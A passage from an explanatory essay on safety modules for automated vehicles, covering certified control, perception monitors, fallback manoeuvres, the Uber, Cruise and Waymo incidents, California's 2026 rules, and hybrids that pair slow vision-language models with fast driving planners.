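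Their answer was to divide the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "flat, dry divided highway at 54 to 56 mph" or "possible ice patches". Engineers prove the car safe within the limits of each domain. A separate part of the software estimates which domain the car is in, using evidence such as the temperature, the map and recent events. For example, when a ball rolls into the street, the car should switch to a domain in which a child may follow the ball. A company could start with one very cautious domain that keeps the car below 20 km/h, and add faster ones as it tests them.

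Koopman and colleagues acknowledged that this might look like "shuffling uncertainty around". The proof about distances remains exact, but it is useful only if the car has picked the right domain, which is a matter of probability. The division of labour still suits a hybrid, because recognising what a ball in the street implies takes broad knowledge, while checking a distance takes almost none. Some engineers now use a vision-language model to choose the limits that a simpler module enforces. But the model can choose the wrong limits, so the safety module is no longer independent of the general system's errors.

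Intel paid for this study and employed one of its three authors. The study's criticisms carry some extra weight because the company had reason to prefer a more favorable result.

### The formula needs an obstacle to measure

Every RSS calculation starts from a list of objects with positions and speeds. If the sensing software misses a pedestrian, the module has no gap to calculate and will approve a trajectory through the spot where the pedestrian is standing. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a list of objects that doesn't match the actual road.

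Small errors can matter as much as complete misses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle 150 metres away. The car must start braking at 3 metres per second squared if the vehicle is in its lane, but can carry on if the vehicle is on the verge. The two positions may be only 5 metres apart, so an error of less than 4 per cent of the distance can lead to the wrong decision. A system can also detect objects that aren't there and brake unnecessarily, or misread the colour of a traffic light and get the right of way wrong.

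They proposed redundancy as the remedy, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect each object. They estimated that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing. If each of two subsystems makes a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 30,000, and the mistakes are independent, both make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But fog that blinds a camera may also weaken a laser scanner, and the more often the two fail together, the closer the rate of joint mistakes gets to one in 30,000 hours.

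Other verified monitors have the same gap. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) proved a runtime monitor correct and tested it on a simulated racing car driven by a neural network. They assumed an accurate model of the car and gave the monitor the positions of the track boundary and obstacles. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, a study of model racing cars, assumed that an opposing car would keep its speed and direction for a short time. This is stronger than the assumption in RSS, where the front car may brake at any rate up to *B*.

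Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Certified Control* that the usual safety module checks the wrong component. They argued that controlling a car's steering and brakes is simpler and less prone to error than interpreting its sensor data. A module that checks the controller but accepts the output of a large neural network for vision leaves the weaker component unchecked. Engineers cannot easily verify that network either, because they have no specification to check it against. They use machine learning for vision precisely because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels make a pedestrian.

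### Making the complex part supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues concluded that giving the safety module its own, simpler perception would not work, though they found the idea attractive at first. They wanted a module that was simple enough to verify, prevented collisions across a wide range of conditions, and did not intervene when the road was clear. They thought that a conventional module could have any two of these properties but not all three.

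Snow makes it hard to design a simple module that brakes for obstacles. A LiDAR scanner measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, and snowflakes reflect them too. A module that brakes when 10 per cent of the measured points are close will brake for snow, and might still miss a motorcycle that accounts for fewer points than that. Raising the threshold to 90 per cent will make it miss far more obstacles. Telling snow from motorcycles requires complicated software that engineers may not be able to verify.

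Certified control gets round this by giving the hard part of the job to the complex system. The main controller has to send each proposed action together with a certificate, a package of evidence that the action is safe. To continue ahead, it goes through four steps:

1. The LiDAR unit measures thousands of points and attaches a digital signature, so that no other component can alter or invent them.
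2. The main controller removes the points that it takes to be snow and selects a grid of the remaining ones across the lane ahead.
3. The monitor checks that every point in the grid lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the grid reaches all four edges of the lane's cross-section, and that no two neighbouring points are too far apart.
4. If the grid passes, the car continues. If not, the monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

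Each point is physical evidence that nothing blocked the laser pulse on its way there. If the controller misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and removes its points, it leaves a hole in the grid, and the monitor rejects the certificate. The monitor can do this without recognizing snow, because checking an answer is different from finding one. The unverified sorting program was safe to use for the same reason.

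Jackson and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted certificates when the way ahead was clear. They then altered the controller to wrongly filter out plastic cables, which stood in for branches, and the monitor rejected the certificates. They gave no error rates for either test.

The monitor had 32 lines of code, against 2,162 for the controller and the libraries it used. The researchers proved the monitor correct by hand. They also used an automated solver, Z3, to confirm that, in rows of up to about 100 points, no obstacle wider than the permitted spacing could fit between the points. For comparison, they cite a verified operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines that took 25 to 30 person-years of work. Premise 2 holds very well for the monitor's part of the job.

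Two other certificates for finding the lane gave weaker results. In the first, the monitor checked that the proposed lane lines were parallel and the right distance apart, and that they matched markings in the camera image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several errors, most of them probably brief, since openpilot always corrected itself within a few seconds. It also rejected good lane lines when the paint had faded or queuing cars hid the markings. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which Jackson and colleagues considered too slow for a real car.

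The second lane certificate added LiDAR points. Bright streaks of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like lane markings to a camera, and Jackson and colleagues cite a Tesla that nearly drove into a barrier, presumably for this reason. They imitated the error by raising one line of tape above the floor. The monitor rejected the false lane because its points were not at ground level. However, the monitor relied on the controller for the position of the ground.

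### What the experiments left unproved

The proof covers only the LiDAR monitor's check that a certain rectangle of space is clear of objects above a certain size. The lane certificates are supposed to establish that this rectangle is the car's lane, but nobody had verified them. A thin pole or a slanting object could fit between the LiDAR points. The monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so it would stop the car for both, losing the breadth the general system was meant to supply. The check also doesn't account for a pedestrian about to step into the rectangle. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS rules to the certificates to handle crossing traffic.

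Some of the gaps were in the engineering. The model car could not measure its speed accurately, so the monitor always assumed the maximum. The LiDAR points were unsigned in the experiments, though a timing test suggested that a simple scheme could sign and check 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds. The sensors, brakes and steering still have to work, because a certificate cannot correct false distances from the scanner.

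The controller must also produce evidence for its decisions that the monitor can check. An end-to-end system that turns camera images straight into steering commands produces no such evidence on its own. Engineers could perhaps train it to output evidence alongside its commands, but they would have to hope that the evidence really supported those commands.

### Monitors for perception since 2025

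Recent work has mostly tried to detect when perception is unreliable, which is easier than proving it correct. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) trained a monitor made of fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true, to recognise circumstances in which a perception component makes hazardous errors. It scored the monitor on how much it improved safety and how much it reduced availability, because every false alarm takes a working component out of use. The evaluation assumed that another monitor would detect when the car left its operational design domain.

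*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) divides the task between two monitors. A function monitor checks whether the car is behaving correctly. An anomaly monitor looks for scenes unlike those from development and testing, a check that human habits lack. If either monitor finds a problem, responsibility can pass to a human safety operator, who must confirm that the problem is over before the car's own system regains control. Engineers can prove less about the anomaly monitor than about an RSS module, because novelty is harder to specify than a distance.

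Another approach accepts that perception will be wrong and tries to bound or correct the error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) builds on earlier research on perception contracts, which specify how large an error the rest of the system can tolerate. *Planning to Stop* (2026) follows Certified Control in separating the component that proposes a motion from the one that checks it, and applies the idea to robots that are not round. Its guarantee covers a limited stretch of motion and applies to a real robot only if the regions used in the proof enclose what they are supposed to, the robot completes the motion in finite time, and its controller does what the certificate specifies.

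Most of these designs respond to uncertainty by braking, stopping or handing over control. Jackson and colleagues thought it reasonable to stop a car whose software could not produce a good certificate, even if the road was clear. They conceded that this becomes a problem when the intervention is itself risky.

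## When stopping or braking is not the safe response

Most of the safety modules described so far protect people by braking or stopping. This works for a saw, which is harmless anywhere once its blade stops. A car, however, can be dangerous if it stops on a level crossing, in the fast lane of a motorway or in front of an ambulance.

Simply shutting down is even worse, because a moving car still has to be steered. In October 2021 a test car belonging to Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the likely cause. A diagnostic function could mistake a tiny rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location, and the driving system turned itself off. The car crashed within two and a half seconds of the shutdown.

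### What it takes to keep going

Suppose a car's main computer fails when the car is travelling at 30 km/h and is 5 metres from a level crossing. If the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the normal European limit, it stops after about 9 metres, with its front on the tracks. If it holds its speed, it clears a crossing 10 metres wide in 2.4 seconds, about a third of a second longer than it would take to stop. But if traffic is queuing on the far side, the car should brake at 8 metres per second squared, which would stop it just short of the tracks. To choose correctly, the fallback needs data on where the tracks are and whether the road beyond them is clear.

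Other places demand more of the fallback:

| Where the car is | Where it should end up | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| A quiet street | Stopped in its lane | Brakes and steering, for a few seconds |
| A level crossing | Beyond the tracks, or short of them | The same, plus the motor, a view ahead and a map |
| The fast lane of a motorway | On the hard shoulder | All of these, plus a view to the side and rear, and software that can change lanes |
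| In front of an ambulance | Out of its way | All of these, plus the ability to recognise the ambulance and find a gap |

In the first three rows, the car has to be fail-operational for long enough to reach the right place. In the last row, the car may have no fault, but it still has to move after stopping because its software could not determine what to do.

An ordinary car relies on its driver as a backup. If the power steering fails, the driver can still turn the wheel with more effort, and the brake pedal usually works without the electronics. A driverless car instead needs a second computer that can run at least a reduced version of the driving software, a second way to apply the brakes, a second steering motor, separate power supplies, and enough sensors to still see in every direction that matters if one fails. These parts cost money, add weight, and can also fail.

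The software is probably the more serious problem for the argument for hybrids, because Premise 2 relies on the safety module having a small job. Stopping in lane on a quiet street is a small job, but a module that can cross two lanes of fast traffic to reach the shoulder has to do most of what the main system does. A company can keep the job small by keeping its cars off motorways, but it then gives up some of the breadth it wanted from the general system.

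### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

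| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman. The system classes her as a vehicle outside its path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The system switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | The system classes her as a bicycle, still outside its path |
| 1.5 | It classes her as "other" again, now partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her |
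| 1.2 | It classes her as a bicycle directly ahead, with no room to steer around her. It holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The system detected the woman early enough, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

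Three things could still have stopped the car or slowed it sharply. The first was Uber's software. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for braking that built up faster than a set rate. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told investigators it added this delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software would brake up to its limits only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether, not if it would just make the collision less severe.

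By a simple calculation, the car would have hit the woman at about 28 km/h instead of 63 if it had braked at a constant 7 metres per second squared from the start of the one-second delay. But Uber's second limit let the braking increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Under that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h, so removing the delay alone would have helped only slightly.

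The second was Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was to avoid conflicts between the two systems rather than false alarms. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other, and that the brake module had no way to rank commands from two sources. Anyone adding a second safety system therefore has to design how the two share the brakes.

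Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to get past. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. These figures are favourable because Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors. The system was designed to respond to pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at slightly more than that when the simulated braking began.

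The third was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had treated her as the main safeguard in an emergency, but the car didn't alert her when it began to suppress braking.

Uber had accepted a high miss rate from its braking software to avoid false alarms, and relied on a person to catch what the software missed. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking systems available during automated driving. Uber also changed its own software to keep an object's past positions when reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as the software's limits allowed even when braking could not prevent a collision.

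### Missed hazards and needless braking

Uber's worry was reasonable because real emergencies are rare, while harmless things that resemble them, such as a drifting plastic bag or a cyclist who wobbles towards the lane, are common. Suppose a hypothetical fleet meets 100 real hazards and 100,000 harmless lookalikes in a year, and engineers can set its braking module to high, medium or low sensitivity. In this example, every missed hazard causes a crash, and needless braking sometimes causes one because the driver behind is too close.

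| Setting | Hazards missed | Needless brakings | Crashes if 1 needless braking in 100 causes one | Crashes if 1 in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1 | 5,000 | 51 | 6 |
| Moderate | 10 | 500 | 15 | 10.5 |
| Reluctant | 40 | 50 | 40.5 | 40 |

The sensitive module brakes for only 5 per cent of the lookalikes, yet it brakes needlessly about fifty times for every real hazard. Engineers who ride in such a car all day have an incentive to make it less sensitive. They would be right to choose the moderate setting in dense traffic, but the sensitive one is best on emptier roads.

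The best setting also depends on how severe the crashes are. If the engineers count hitting a pedestrian as ten times as bad as a rear-end crash, the sensitive setting is best even in dense traffic, with a score of 60 against 105 for the moderate setting.

A module can also start with a mild response. Uber's software did nothing for a second while it checked. Gentle braking during that second would have done little harm if the alarm had been false. Better perception helps more, because it can reduce false alarms and missed hazards at the same time. But the work on certified control found that improving perception is the hard part of the problem.

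Automated cars are often hit from behind. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. A study cited by the California State Assembly found that rear-end collisions made up 58 per cent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022. These figures don't show how many of the crashes followed a needless stop, since people also run into cars that brake for good reason. But federal regulators investigated Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, over inappropriate hard braking, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall.

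### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise's best-known crash involved a car that moved when it should have stayed where it was. On 2 October 2023:

1. A car with a human driver hit a woman in the lane next to a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car had correctly detected and tracked both of them.
2. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her.
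3. The Cruise car stopped.
4. Its software classed the collision as a side impact. It therefore began to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
5. The car dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, for 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

The sequence comes from an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, reported by Fortune (2024), Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* and IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. According to Fox Business, Exponent traced the decision to move to three errors: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

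Pulling over is normally the better fallback because a car that leaves the traffic lane is less likely to cause a second crash (see the motorway row in the table above). After this collision it was the more harmful choice, because the woman was under the car. A module that checked only for obstacles ahead would probably have missed her and approved the manoeuvre too.

An emergency stop requires less understanding of the scene than pulling over does, but some part of the system still has to choose between them. The car had been tracking the woman moments earlier. A rule that kept the car stopped after any collision until it had located everyone it had been tracking nearby might have prevented the dragging. But such a rule would also leave more cars stopped in traffic after minor bumps, and it would depend on the same perception that failed here.

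Cruise said in a statement that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise then commissioned an investigation, which produced two reports that Koopman (2024) examined. The longer report, at 109 pages, mostly covers who knew what and who told whom. The other is Exponent's 86-page technical analysis.

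The changes that followed were mainly to the company itself. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine other executives, lost 24 per cent of its workforce and ended its expansion plans. General Motors later closed the robotaxi service and kept the technology for its driver-assistance system.

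### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The timeline comes from Waymo's (2026) filing to the state's utilities regulator and the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

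| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first lights go dark. Waymo's cars treat them as four-way stops, with few problems |
| 14:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| About 17:00 | The cars' requests for remote confirmation far exceed the usual number. Some cars wait at dark junctions |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out. A stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
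| 17:32 | Fire crews set out for another fire. A Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the removal of its cars |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of obstructions than at any other time that day |

The driving software had a workable rule for dark traffic signals and usually followed it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early on, when it had far fewer cars.

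Waiting for a remote worker's answer is sensible when one car's software is uncertain. When hundreds of cars do this at once, the delays can become long, even though each car behaves as it does on a quiet day. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. The cars hardly wait if 30 requests arrive each minute, but if 50 arrive, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour it contains 300 cars, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes.

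Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so workers might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which a car could not continue without outside help, although it said ordinary congestion caused some of them. The car eventually drove on in more than 96 per cent of cases. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, one of which lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thought the true number was higher.

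Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is fair, but good management was necessary because the software tends to make the cars wait. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis stopping in place during an earthquake, flood or fire. City officials share this concern and want the requirements for companies to increase with the size of their fleets.

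Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, it apologised and described further training for its hotline staff, but would not say how many remote workers it has for each car.

### California's rules of 2026

California revised its rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. Manufacturers must now describe how their driving system reaches a minimal risk condition, which is the fallback if the main system fails. They must also describe what California State Assembly staff call a failure mitigation strategy, which brings the car to a controlled stop if that fallback fails too.

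Other parts of the rules address the problems in San Francisco. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Local officials can also declare a zone that automated cars must leave or avoid, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The DMV, which previously could only suspend or revoke a permit, can now limit a company's fleet size, speeds, locations or operation in bad weather.

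Companies must also report each "vehicle immobilization" and state whether the car was on rail tracks, whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. For cars in testing, they must report hard braking on faster roads and the type of object that seemed to trigger it. This gives regulators some information about needless interventions as well as crashes.

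However, the definition of immobilization covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive, on the spot or remotely. It excludes a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes while it waits for a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and then drives off by itself. Under this definition, more than 96 per cent of Waymo's long stops during the power cut would not have been reportable as immobilizations.

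## Joining a slow reasoning model to a fast driving module

The advising arrangement is a good first test of premise 3, that a hybrid gains the narrow module's reliability and keeps the general system's breadth. The general system can affect the car only through its advice, so the advice has to arrive in time and in a form the module can use, and the module has to handle wrong advice.

### Why the advice is always old

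A driving controller typically issues a new command every 50 to 100 milliseconds. A VLM takes much longer, partly because it is large and partly because it runs the whole network again for each piece of its answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning*, measured the delay for two large models accessed over the internet. A language model given a text description of the scene took 4.13 seconds on average to choose a series of manoeuvres, and a VLM given the image took 10.24 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 57 metres in 4.13 seconds and 142 metres in 10.24. Smaller models on a local processor are faster, but the ones described below that answer in words still take 0.4 to 1.2 seconds, or 8 to 24 control cycles of 50 milliseconds.

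Most designs run the reasoning model and the driving module asynchronously, so the driving module never waits and uses the most recent advice available. If the reasoning model takes *L* seconds to answer and starts on a new image every *T* seconds, the advice in use is based on an image between *L* and *L* + *T* seconds old. When *L* is one second and *T* is two, a car driving at 50 km/h has moved between 14 and 42 metres since the camera took that image.

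### What the general system can send

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, separate explicit guidance, such as written reasons, from implicit guidance, such as numbers taken from inside the model. Designers have used four main channels, which would look something like this at the crossing with the officer:

| Channel | What the general system might send | What engineers can check |
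|---|---|---|
| Symbolic instruction | "Go straight on slowly when waved" | Whether the instruction is on the permitted list |
| Rough trajectory | A few points across the junction, with times | Whether the path is clear |
| Planner settings | A lower target speed and a smaller penalty for passing the red light | Whether each setting is within its range |
| Internal features | Several thousand numbers | Only how the car drives with them |

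The channels that are easier to check carry less information. A driving module that receives only "slow down" gets no information about whether the reason is a child or a patch of gravel.

Three systems from 2024 set the pattern for later work. In DriveVLM-Dual, a vision-language model (VLM) proposed a trajectory at a low rate and a conventional planner refined it, but the planner had no access to anything else the VLM had worked out. *ASSCG* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AsyncDriver took a feature from inside a 13-billion-parameter language model, stored it, and mixed it into the fast planner's calculations with a learned weight. The planner could reuse the stored feature for many frames. FASIONAD focused on when to consult the slow model, and consulted it when the fast planner was uncertain about its own path.

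Chen and colleagues combined the first and third channels. In their design, a small VLM in the car reduces the camera image to a list of objects with distances and directions. A language model in the cloud uses the list to choose a sequence of instructions ("left", "right" or "keep") and a driving style that sets the target speed. A conventional route-search program then looks for the path round the obstacles with the lowest total score. Steps that carry out the current instruction lower the score, steps that delay it raise the score slightly, and steps that contradict it raise the score a lot. Because the instructions only affect the score, the program can disregard one that would lead to a dead end.

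The language model can also change the penalties used to plan the path. In one example, the planned path turned too early, so the model cut the penalty for delay from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.3, after which the turns lined up with the obstacles. In simulation, the complete system finished an obstacle course about 12 per cent sooner than the controller alone, and its largest sideways deviation was about 45 per cent smaller. Chen and colleagues report figures only for successful runs, at a target speed of 15 km/h, so the results are better evidence of smoother driving than of safer driving.

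### A large model at 5 Hz and a small network at 20 Hz

Internal features can be much more up to date than written advice because the large model does not have to write anything. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used this advantage to speed up LMDrive, an open-source system in which a 7-billion-parameter language model follows written directions in the CARLA driving simulator.

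CARLA advances in ticks of 50 milliseconds, but LMDrive reprocesses its whole visual history for every decision, which takes about 89 milliseconds with 40 frames and 169 milliseconds with 100. Its public version, which was the baseline, therefore runs the model on every second tick and repeats the previous command in between.

Much of the reprocessing is unnecessary. As a model of this kind reads its input, each layer computes numbers called keys and values, which it later uses to look back at what it has read. Li and colleagues stored them instead of computing them again, and left the large model's training unchanged. Their system works as follows:

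1. On every fourth tick, or five times a second, the large model processes the newest frame and adds its keys and values to the store.
2. On every tick, a vision encoder processes the current frame, and a small action network with 337 million parameters reads the result together with the store.
3. The action network outputs five points for the car to follow, and a conventional controller turns them into steering, throttle and braking.

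The models take about 32 milliseconds per tick to run the second and third steps, however long the history is. The store can be up to three ticks, or 150 milliseconds, out of date. To prepare the action network for this delay, the researchers withheld a random number of recent frames from the store during training, so the network learned to fill the gap from the current image. This reduced its average path-prediction error from 3.7 to 3.1 centimetres, even in tests where the store was up to date.

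A test on 32 short routes compared LMDrive with the new system. It also included the new action network running at LMDrive's slower rate, to separate the effect of a better network from the effect of more recent commands.

| | LMDrive, 10 Hz | New network, 10 Hz | New network, 20 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of route completed | 37.0% | 82.1% | 94.0% |
| Infraction score (1 means no infractions) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
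| Overall driving score | 28.8 | 34.0 | 32.9 |

The new network accounted for 45 points of the 57-point rise in route completion, and running it twice as often accounted for the other 12. The faster rate also cut red-light violations by a third, from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometre.

The car also hit other vehicles more often, with collisions rising from 3.2 per kilometre with LMDrive to 11.2 with the new system. Li and colleagues note that a car that gets further along its route meets more traffic, but they do not think this explains the whole increase. On longer routes in another simulated town, LMDrive completed 12.7 per cent of the route and scored 5.98, mostly by standing still. The new system completed 85.4 per cent but scored 2.96 because it committed so many infractions.

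On premise 3, this hybrid extended what the car could do without making it reliable. Nothing in the design made reliability likely. The fast part is a trained network with no proof that it is reliable, and it shares a vision encoder with the slow part, so both will miss a cyclist if the encoder does.

The simulation also conceals a timing problem. The software has 50 milliseconds to complete each tick. The models take 32, but the complete step, including handling the sensor data, took 58. CARLA waits for a command before it moves the traffic, so the simulated car still received a fresh command on every tick. On a real road, the same software would have fallen behind schedule. The researchers say they did not optimise the overhead outside the models, and it may be easy to remove. They ran each main configuration only twice, trained the action network in a single simulated town, and warn against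 reading their results as evidence that the system is ready for the road.

*SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses much older features. Its slow part is a video model with 2 billion parameters, trained to predict how a scene will develop. The model updates once a second on its own processor, taking 0.94 seconds each time. A small action network on a second processor combines the features from the latest finished update with current camera images and chooses an action in about 110 milliseconds. By then the features are between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds old.

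The researchers trained the slow model to look ahead for at least as long as its output would stay in use. An update takes 0.94 seconds and the next arrives one second later, so the features must cover 1.94 seconds, which they rounded up to two. This works for traffic that behaves predictably over two seconds. If a pedestrian changes her mind within that time, the action network must rely on the current images alone.

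### Deciding when to consult the slow model

Running a large model on every frame takes a lot of compute, and most frames do not need it. Running it on a fixed schedule is simple but ignores what is happening on the road. FASIONAD runs the slow model when the fast model's estimate of its own uncertainty is high. Ang and colleagues consider such estimates fragile in rare situations with other road users, which are the ones that matter most.

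Another approach is to train a separate component to rate the scene's complexity. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built around a single 4-billion-parameter VLM with two modes. In fast mode, the VLM names a manoeuvre, such as "keep lane, decelerate". In slow mode, it first writes out the road conditions, the important objects, the free lanes and its reasons. Before the VLM generates any text, a small network called the arbiter uses the VLM's visual features to estimate the probability that the scene is complex. If that probability is 0.7 or higher, the planner uses slow mode.

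The researchers tested it on 574 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives, and counted an answer as correct if both the steering and the speed decision matched the label:

| Mode | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 73.87% | 402 ms |
| Always slow | 77.87% | 520 ms |
| Arbiter chooses | 80.14% | 430 ms |

With the arbiter, the planner was 17.39 per cent faster than in slow mode and slightly more accurate. The researchers suggest that written reasoning can do harm in easy scenes by drawing attention to minor or imaginary risks.

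The reported time saving is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Of the 574 scenes, 428 are labelled complex, and the arbiter sent at least 93 per cent of those to slow mode. If each mode took its usual average time, the average across all scenes would be about 484 milliseconds, a saving of only 7 per cent. The reported figure could still be right if slow mode takes longest on simple scenes, even though they require the least reasoning.

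The arbiter's errors matter more for safety. It sent 6.65 per cent of the complex scenes, about 28 of them, to fast mode. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 cut this to 3.42 per cent but raised the average time to 471 milliseconds. When Yang and colleagues tested the arbiter on six sets of harder or unfamiliar scenes, it missed an average of 25.10 per cent of the complex ones. The rate was 33.76 per cent in rain or snow and 38.62 per cent where the driver had to interpret a traffic sign. Signs are often small and off to one side, so a scene that contains an important one can look simple. The arbiter is therefore least reliable in some of the conditions where slow mode is most needed.

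Even in fast mode, this planner takes about eight control cycles to name a manoeuvre, so something else has to steer and brake. Its training used fixed rules to make the written reasons agree with the chosen manoeuvre, and one rule penalises any answer except "stop" when the model reports a red light for its own lane. A model trained this way learns not to follow the officer's wave at the crossing, which is the kind of exception the slow mode was supposed to handle.

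### Learning to ignore advice

The arbiter chooses between two ways of answering but has no way to reject a bad answer. Ang and colleagues added that option to AsyncDriver. On each frame, their gate chooses one of three actions:

- **Query** asks the language model for new advice.
- **Cache** reuses the last advice.
- **Drop** replaces the advice with zeros, so the fast planner drives alone.

To train the gate, the researchers first ran each training scene with eight fixed schedules, ranging from querying the language model on every frame to never querying it. They trained the gate to imitate the schedule that scored best in each scene, then improved it by trial and error, with a small penalty for every query. They tested it on difficult scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark in which simulated traffic reacts to the car. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, comfort, speed and safety.

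| How the planner uses the language model | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 62.05 |
| Random choice of actions, in the gate's proportions | 62.79 |
| One query at the start, then the same advice throughout | 63.71 |
| Query every fifth frame | 64.27 |
| Query every frame | 65.00 |
| Learned gate without Drop | 66.71 |
| Learned gate | 67.28 |

The gate queried the language model on about a fifth of frames, which cut the average time per frame from 0.80 to 0.32 seconds. Querying it every fifth frame took the same time but scored three points lower, so the gain came from better timing and dropping some of the advice.

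The language model's advice was sometimes worse than none. In scenes with high sideways acceleration, the best fixed schedule was never to consult it. In another scene, always following its advice led to a collision, which the planner with the gate avoided after only three queries. The collision part of the score, where higher is better, was 86.02 for the fast planner alone, 85.13 with a query on every frame and 86.99 with the gate. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that more reasoning automatically makes a car safer.

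The researchers also delayed every answer by three frames, and the score fell only to 66.76. This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild, because three frames are 0.3 seconds of simulated time and a query took about 0.8 seconds, or eight frames, on their hardware. Even with the gate, the system took an average of 0.32 seconds to process each 0.1-second frame, so it too needed the simulator to pause.

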